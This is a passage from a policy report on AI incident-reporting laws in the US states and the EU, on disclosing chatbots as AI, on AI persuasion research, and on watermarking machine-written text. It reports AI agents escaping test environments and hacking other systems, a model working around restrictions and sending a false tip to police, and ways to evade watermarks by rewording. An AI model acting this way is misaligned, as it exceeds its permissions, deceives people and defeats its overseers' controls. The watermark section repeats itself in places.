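| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes, without California's rule on the burden of proof |
| First public incident summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, for example on what a company must disclose after an incident. California's agency has no comparable power, so new requirements there would need a new statute. New York's power to add requirements may prove more useful than its shorter deadline, because the important incidents of one year were hard to foresee the year before.

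Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor the unredacted versions of everything it publishes, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

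These terms are decent, but the audit only establishes whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own plan. An auditor could honestly pass a company that fully followed a poor plan. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The act entitles state officials only to the redacted report, so they may know less than the auditor about the company they supervise.

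### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a tougher bill, set out the principle of "trust but verify". The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues explains the reasoning behind this principle. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting for proof of harm may leave people exposed. Because companies have most of the technical knowledge, the state lets them design their own risk management, but it makes them disclose the evidence for it and gives public bodies the means to check. The state then uses what it learns to inform later rules.

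Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but identify weaknesses besides the need for stronger evaluation. California must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it has not yet addressed AI that fully automates AI research. Basic choices also remain open, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

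The reasoning is sound if a law includes both trust and verification, but SB 53 relies much more on trust. It gives no agency the power to inspect a model, order a test or send in an auditor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie report discloses that, since working on it, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

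### What the EU requires for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its infrastructure against intruders, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

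A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories must report infrastructure disruption within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other harm within fifteen. The five-day deadline applies to stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, a case the American laws don't cover.

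Signatories also send the AI Office a safety report on each model, normally by its release, and must usually involve independent evaluators. The public may get a summary, but only if publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers that no American state has. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and require access to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million for the company with $20 billion in revenue.

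The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. According to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's reach.

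The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that an escape is not real-world testing, because the Act defines that as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission can answer that the exemption makes little sense once the test has damaged someone else's computers. The Commission has the stronger argument for models that were already on sale, but the wording favours the companies for unreleased ones, and a court may have to decide.

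### Federal law in the United States

No federal law imposes a general requirement on AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the general rules that might apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about safety. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, no effect on investors and no injured customer.

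Pressure to change this grew after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed a transparency bill. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Other proposals would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight, or to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

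President Trump also tried to stop state AI laws by signing an executive order against them in December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct the Justice Department to challenge one in court. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing such laws anyway.

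Congress could override state laws. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state and local laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced it. Under SB 53, California can let companies meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard.

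### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

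Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* cover a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

SB 53 was in force in July, but it probably didn't require a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the tip, which ended up in a spam folder, did not cause catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Here the model misled the police, not its developer, and it would be hard to argue that the tip showed a materially greater risk of mass casualties. Some of the other cases, in which Claude got around restrictions, come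 closer to requiring a report. Anthropic would not be exempt if the test wasn't designed to provoke deception, but the model would still have had to deceive the company in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

Haiku 4.5 may not be a frontier model under California law. Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used to train the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California encourages companies to report incidents with models below that threshold but does not require them to.

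New York's law had not taken effect, and it would not have required a report anyway, because New York and Illinois copied California's list of incidents. In the EU, officers never acted on the tip, so it caused none of the harms that make an incident serious. Federal law did not require a report either, because Anthropic had exposed no personal data as far as is known, and no investor would have considered the tip material. On the published facts, Anthropic had no duty under any of these laws to tell the police, a regulator or the public, and it disclosed the case voluntarily.

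The deadlines run from discovery or reasonable belief, so a wider list of incidents would not have prevented the delay. If a model does something reportable on 1 July and the developer notices it in the logs on 1 September, the report is due on 4 September in New York and on 16 September in California. No state sets a deadline for companies to review their logs. The only constraint is the framework, which must describe how the company identifies incidents. If a company promised weekly reviews in its framework and skipped them, California could fine it for breaking that promise.

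These laws also do not give the affected party a right to be told about an incident. A prompt warning would have helped the police department more than it would have helped any emergency office in California. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent those two months investigating it.

### Compliance so far

Companies have published the required documents, which was easy for most of them because they already wrote frameworks and system cards. But it is less clear whether OpenAI broke SB 53 when it left the Pro version out of its system card for GPT-5.4. That depends on whether Pro counts as a substantially modified model, and the law lets each company define in its own framework how much change is enough.

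In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with another release, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI disagreed, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute shows how hard it is to hold a company to rules that it wrote and can change.

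Nobody outside government knows how many incidents companies have reported to California or how the state has handled them. The first annual summary will give totals without names. A low number could mean that few incidents occurred, that the definition excluded them, or that companies did not report them.

### First step, too weak or too heavy

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a first step that builds evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law because it avoids rigid technical requirements and approval before release, and argues that lawmakers should collect information first because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour.

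Critics on the other side think information is not enough. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law, SB 53, provides only "disclosure of intentions" where safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. SB 1047, the tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits, created a regulatory board and banned some deployments. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

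*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that bills like California's impose complex procedures and costs on the whole country that far outweigh the local benefits, and that the Constitution reserves regulation of the national market for Congress. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, shortly before Newsom signed SB 53.

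So far, little evidence supports this objection as it applies to published reports. A system card satisfies the release duty, and the full duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The three states' texts are so similar that a company could write one framework for all of them and meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The objection is stronger when applied to separate registrations, fees and, eventually, several different audits. A single federal standard would remove that duplication, but suspending the state laws for three years without replacing them would also eliminate the reports.

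The critics who call SB 53 too weak have the stronger case. The law did not require a report of the Philadelphia tip, and quite possibly not of the far more serious attack on Hugging Face, although lawmakers wanted this kind of early warning. Requiring reports of near misses would burden companies little, and regulators could keep the details confidential.

### How close this comes to a drug trial

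In 2021, *Nature* called for trials of models like those for new medicines, which follow a plan fixed in advance. SB 53 requires a similar plan, but the company writes it and can change it. In Illinois, an outsider will also check whether the company followed its plan. None of the three states requires an official to approve a model before its release.

In the EU, the Commission can test a model and take it off the market, but it acts after release, so its power is more like a recall than an approval. China, by contrast, requires developers to file with the authorities before they offer a chatbot to the public.

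Approval would require a passing standard, and nobody has agreed on one. A drug regulator can compare recovery rates in two groups of patients, but AI evaluators still dispute how to measure whether a model might escape control. Approval based on today's tests could give false reassurance, particularly for models that can detect when they are being tested. A regulator could at least require developers to file their test plans before they have results, which would stop them from leaving out tests that went badly.

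The American laws also don't cover the ability that prompted *Nature*'s request. A system that misled millions of voters would cause no injury or property damage, so it would not pose a catastrophic risk as the laws define it. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, requires signatories to assess each model for harmful manipulation, as well as for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

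## Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The laws on catastrophic risk hardly touch persuasion, but other laws offer a more modest protection by requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. *Nature* called for this in a 2021 editorial on Project Debater. The EU has required it of most chatbots since 2 August 2026, and several American states have their own rules.

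The first reason to tell people that they are dealing with AI is consent. Someone who contacts a debt helpline may be willing to tell a counsellor about her gambling but not a company's software, and she can make that choice only if she knows which is answering. She also needs to know this to judge how much weight to give the reply, since "I got out of debt this way myself" is evidence only when a person says it. If the advice turns out badly, knowing that it came from software lets her complain to the company that runs it instead of looking for an invented counsellor called Anna.

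### Why people cannot rely on their own judgement

People need to be told when they are dealing with AI because they often cannot recognise it by themselves. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, tested this with versions of the Turing test. In their 2024 experiment, 500 people chatted for five minutes with a person or a program and then judged which it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real humans only 67% of the time. In the 2025 version, 284 participants chatted with a person and a program side by side and had to pick the person. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of the rounds that included it.

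GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, it won only 36% of its rounds. This suggests that people can often recognize an ordinary assistant, but one instructed to pass for a person can do so very well. People most need to be told that they are dealing with AI when the operator wants it to seem human, which is also when the operator is least willing to tell them.

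### Article 50(1) of the AI Act

Article 50(1) requires the provider, not the deployer, to design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. A town hall that subscribes to a finished chatbot can rely on the provider's notice. If the town hall has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name, it counts as the provider and is itself responsible for the notice.

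The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as sufficient disclosure, though they don't bind the courts. A prominent banner or a spoken sentence at the start of a call is usually enough. A line in the terms of use, a vague reference to an "assistant" or a statement that the service uses LLMs is not. The Commission expects repeated reminders where people are more likely to be misled or to become attached, for example with health advice, financial advice and companion chatbots. The system must also disclose that it is AI when asked.

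An AI agent that books a table or negotiates a contract has to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The law firm Reed Smith lists this among the key clarifications in the Commission's final guidelines. The restaurant then knows whom to hold to the booking. But Article 50(1) itself mentions only that a person is interacting with AI, so a court might not require the agent to disclose whom it is acting for.

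A provider doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with AI if this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person in the circumstances. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where there is almost no doubt. A coding tool available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot on a public website doesn't, because its users could include children, elderly people and others who may not recognise that it is AI. Police can use an undercover AI system without telling people if a law authorises it, but a chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must be labelled as AI.

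National authorities enforce the duty, but the AI Office does so when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, the same limit as for missing training-data summaries. The limit is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

### Bot and chatbot laws in American states

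California's bot law of 2019 is much narrower than the European rule. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell them something or influence their vote. Someone who used an undisclosed bot only to argue about religion would not break the law. It covers only online platforms with at least ten million monthly American visitors. Newer state laws don't require proof that anyone meant to deceive.

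| Law | Who must give notice | When | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | Users of bots that mislead people to win a sale or a vote | During the communication | No penalty of its own |
| Utah, 2024, amended 2025 | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | When a consumer clearly asks; at the start of high-risk services in licensed professions | Up to $2,500 per violation |
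| Maine, 2025 | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human | Unfair trade practices law |
| New York, 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, with reminders every three hours | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation |

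The companion laws deal with people who know at first that they are talking to software but may gradually forget it. Someone who chats with the same character for an hour every evening would see New York's daily notice, but would never see a reminder that appears only after three hours. California does not require recurring reminders for adults, and it requires a first notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they are talking to a human.

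### How much a conversation changes opinions

Project Debater lost to Harish Natarajan in 2019, but newer models have overtaken human debaters, at least in writing. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few personal facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in about 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* adds that three in four participants recognised the AI, and that people who believed they were debating an AI moved closer to its position. The belief may not have caused the agreement, since a strong argument may itself have made them suspect a machine.

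*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked with AI models, ordinary people, professional canvassers or elite debaters without being told which were machines. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Relative to a neutral chat, the debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while the AI models moved them by about 13.

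The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied in under a second. Models limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

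In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, though each person had only £1 to give. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models also outperform standard campaign advertisements.

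All these researchers paid people to discuss a set topic, which gives a chatbot an opportunity to persuade that it rarely gets in daily life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A broader index of three questions showed a small effect that was just statistically significant. Other participants used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view, which moved them by 21 points.

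The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. Four in ten of its users never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The rest usually saw only a brief remark in a conversation about something else. A company could promote an idea more aggressively, or train the model to persuade instead of only changing its hidden instructions, but users might notice. Even this restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

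In this study, an open conversation is one in which the chatbot argued its case outright. The chatbot had no label and did not announce its aim, so the 21 points are not evidence for or against telling people they are dealing with AI.

### Does an AI label weaken persuasion?

*Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)*, a survey of earlier research, describes mixed results on AI labels. In some experiments, people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label, while in others the label barely lowered the ratings. But an argument that people rate as weak may still change their opinions, so a better test measures those opinions before and after they see it.

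In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested AI labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly labelled the message as the work of an expert AI model, labelled it as the work of a human policy expert, or gave it no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by only 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a label that removes even a fifth of the messages' effect.

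*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) repeated the test in live conversations a week before Article 50 took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The bot moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label in the EU's design. The experiment's statistical test ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

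Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label may have failed because participants already knew they were talking to AI. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, whether or not they had seen a label. That explanation doesn't work for Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where only 31% of the people without a label thought AI had written the message, compared with about 95% of those with the AI label. People learned from that label that AI had written the message, but they were persuaded just as much as people who saw no label.

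In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence (2026)*, labels also failed to reduce the influence of a chatbot that tended to agree with people, though they changed people's opinion of it. Some of the 2,610 participants saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human. Others saw a warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong.

The Commission hopes that telling people they are dealing with AI will help them calibrate their trust, but these experiments give little support for this, at least for facts and arguments. The argument from consent doesn't depend on better calibration, since the woman with the debts has a right to know she is talking to software even if she would have followed the same advice either way. But a government can't rely on a label to protect voters from manipulation if the manipulation works just as well with the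 label as without it.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

People can feel wronged when they aren't told they are dealing with AI, even if nobody shows that the AI changed their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, although the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI. In some comments, the model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

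According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did. The human rate came from the forum's ordinary users and not from a randomised comparison, so the ratio is rough. The researchers also noted that no user had said they suspected AI was writing the comments.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. The researchers argued that the subject was important and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as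 far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

The case also suggests that a label might do more than it did in the experiments when a message relies on false testimony rather than a long list of statistics. Gallegos and colleagues tested evidence and expert opinion, which a reader can judge without knowing the author. The Zurich accounts also relied on invented experience, and a label would have made it plain that the supposed rape victim did not exist.

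### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments on how much people trust someone who admits to using AI at work. Participants read about, for example, a lecturer who used AI for grading or a designer who used it for a client. Disclosing this lowered trust by about 16% for the lecturer and 20% for the designer. Adding that a human had checked the work didn't remove the penalty. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

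This loss of trust gives designers a reason to hide their use of AI. A legal duty to disclose it would not prevent the loss, but honest designers would no longer be the only ones to suffer it. The results may not apply to chatbots, because people don't expect a chatbot's work to be done by hand. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the AI label had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards the bot.

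### Stating the aim and the sponsor

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed one group of participants both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. The shift in their opinions fell by about half, to 6.3 points. These participants wrote slightly more messages than people without a label, so leaving early does not explain the smaller shift. They also argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Few campaigns are likely to disclose this information voluntarily.

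A much vaguer warning also works. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a model tried to persuade them, some participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%. Telling them which side the model would take made no significant difference. Their trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

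People seem to resist persuasion when they expect it, and the word "AI" alone doesn't create that expectation. Timing may matter too. Participants in Velez and colleagues' open conversation rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than people did after a neutral chat. But they gave that rating afterwards, and the conversation had still shifted their views.

A general warning would be easy to require because it doesn't depend on what a company admits about its aims. But if every chatbot carried one, people might stop reading it or become suspicious of accurate advice. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also weakens beneficial persuasion, such as correcting a false belief about a vaccine. A notice stating a chatbot's actual aim would distinguish a campaign's chatbot from a library's, but the deployer would have to report that aim honestly. An auditor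 could compare the stated aim with the system prompt. Velez and colleagues also suggest asking a chatbot the same questions over time to see whether its answers become more political, which requires only black-box access.

The sponsor's name is the easiest addition to justify because an authority can check it against a contract or a payment, whereas an aim is partly open to interpretation. EU rules already require advertisers to label political adverts and name the sponsor. Those rules don't govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose them as a model. A vaccination campaign would lose some of its influence under the same rule, which is a real drawback. But a public body that wants people's trust should not depend on their being unaware of its aims.

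### Checking compliance

Anyone can check a known chatbot for a notice and then ask it whether it is human, and both checks are necessary. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who had set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was real. He fell on the way and later died. The chat had a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies had pushed it off the screen. Under the Commission's guidelines, a chatbot has to correct such a misunderstanding during the conversation, so an inspector who looked only for the opening notice would miss the more serious failure.

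Bots that pose as ordinary users are much harder to catch, as the moderators of Change My View discovered. California's 2019 law has led to hardly any known enforcement. An early version of the bill would have required platforms to investigate reports of suspected bots, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that anonymous people might have to prove who they were. By early December 2026, Article 50(1) had applied for only four months, which is too short to judge reliably how well companies obey it.

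## Marking machine-written text

When someone copies a chatbot's reply into an email, an essay or a news article, the notice in the chat window does not go with it. Lawmakers in Europe, China and California have therefore also required marks in the output itself that let software recognise it later. These marks work much better for images than for text.

### Why text is harder to mark than an image

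An image file can hold metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture. Many companies use C2PA, an open standard for a signed note that records which camera or program made a file. A screenshot removes the note, but a developer can also mark the picture itself by changing thousands of pixels too slightly for anyone to see.

Text pasted into an email keeps little except its characters. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, points out that signed metadata needs a richer file format and is easy to remove. Word choice survives copying, but a 200-word paragraph offers only a few hundred choices, all visible to the reader.

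### How a statistical watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, introduced a method simple enough to follow by hand.

Before the model picks each token, the watermarking software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and others. The division looks random and changes with every previous token, so no word has a permanent advantage. The software then raises the score of each favoured token. Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely and only "large" is favoured. Raising its score by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so the model picks "large" 73% of the time. If the model is 99.9% sure that the next word is "Paris", raising the score of every alternative by 1 only lowers that to 99.7%. The watermark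 therefore rarely introduces factual errors, but it is also almost undetectable in factual passages.

The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It repeats the division at each position and counts the favoured tokens. If the favoured share of the vocabulary is g, a text of T words written without the key should contain about gT favoured words (treating words and tokens as the same thing). With s favoured words, the score is:

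z = (s − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance deviation. With g = 0.5 and 130 favoured words out of 200:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score this high, so this is strong evidence. With 16 favoured words out of 25:

z = (16 − 12.5) / √6.25 = 1.4

A language model's text can be watermarked by making the model favour a randomly chosen half of its tokens (words or parts of words) at each step. A detector then counts the favoured tokens. If a passage has 16 favoured tokens out of 25, the result is inconclusive, because about one unmarked passage in nine would have at least that many by chance. Almost the same share would be strong evidence of a watermark in a passage of 200 tokens. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" (2023) reports detection from as few as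 25 tokens, but this requires the model to favour the chosen tokens strongly. A passage with 22 favoured tokens out of 25 would score 3.8, which means its count is 3.8 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

Replacing a quarter of the words at random removes almost half of the mark's signal, because a position keeps its signal only if both its word and the one before it survive, which happens 56% of the time. The surplus of 30 falls to about 17 and z to 2.4. Some watermarks base the division on several previous words, which makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out. With four previous words, only 24% of positions would survive the same editing, and z would drop to 1.

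### SynthID-Text and its test on Gemini

A watermark that favours some words changes how often a model uses them. Google's SynthID-Text largely avoids this by choosing each token through a tournament. The software draws candidates from the model's usual probabilities, gives each a score that depends on a watermarking key, and pairs them off. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances to the next round, until one is left. Averaged over many possible keys, each token is chosen as often as it would be in ordinary random sampling.

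Google added its SynthID watermark to its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and compared marked with unmarked answers from ordinary use. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the comparison covered about 20 million answers and used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to measure quality. The difference was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), and raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. These thumbs ratings are a crude measure, but with so many answers a noticeable loss of quality would probably have shown up. The ratings don't show whether the detector works, and Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that SynthID "isn’t a silver bullet" for identifying AI-generated content.

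The argument over quality came back in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would use a version of SynthID-Text in Claude. Critics said that any influence on word choice must make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Google's test supports her claim, at least for everyday chat.

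### How much editing the marks survive

OpenAI uses a different watermark, textGrain, which limits how much the marking can reduce the natural variety of the model's output. This makes the output less repetitive but the mark harder to detect, as *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) shows. Rijo (2026) reports the company's own figures in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. A detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages, and 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

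SynthID-Text has a similar weakness. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) tested it on Google's open model Gemma 2 and found that paraphrasing or summarising a text can degrade detection even when the meaning stays the same. So a watermark mostly identifies text that has been pasted with few changes. That may be enough for a newsroom that wants to keep track of its own copy, but a propagandist can avoid detection by having an unmarked model reword the text.

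Unmarked models are easy to find because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the watermarking step. Puccetti suggests structural marking for these models, which puts the watermark into the weights, though a user who trains the model further may weaken the watermark.

### False accusations

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which students wrote 900 themselves and a watermarked model wrote 100. A detector that catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 80 machine-written essays and 9 student-written ones. If it actually wrongly flags 5%, it would flag 45 student-written essays, more than a third of all the essays flagged.

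The true false-positive rate can be much higher than advertised. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), Dao, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 keys to test seven text watermarks and three image watermarks, including SynthID-Text and their own reconstruction of textGrain. In the worst cases, a detector supposed to flag 1% of unmarked content flagged more than 40% of it.

They trace this to two causes. Many watermarks guarantee the rate only as an average over all possible keys, but a company picks one key and keeps it. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a company using the tenth key would still flag 10% of human writing. textGrain averaged near 1%, with some keys well above that. The detector that Google probably uses for SynthID-Text has a different problem. Its threshold comes from a sample of unmarked text, so it holds only for similar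 text. On Python code, every key that Dao and colleagues tried exceeded the target.

The first problem has a fairly cheap remedy. If the average false-alarm rate at some threshold is t, then at most a share t ÷ a of the keys can have a rate above a, or the average would be higher than t. A company that wants no more than 0.5% of keys to exceed a rate of 0.5% should therefore set:

t = 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

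A stricter threshold can lower the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40,000. In the favoured-word method, a 200-word text would then need about 129 favoured words to be flagged, instead of 117. For most of the watermarks, this reduces detection only slightly, but it does not fix a detector whose threshold was set using the wrong kind of text. Dao and colleagues advise against using such detectors where a false alarm does serious damage.

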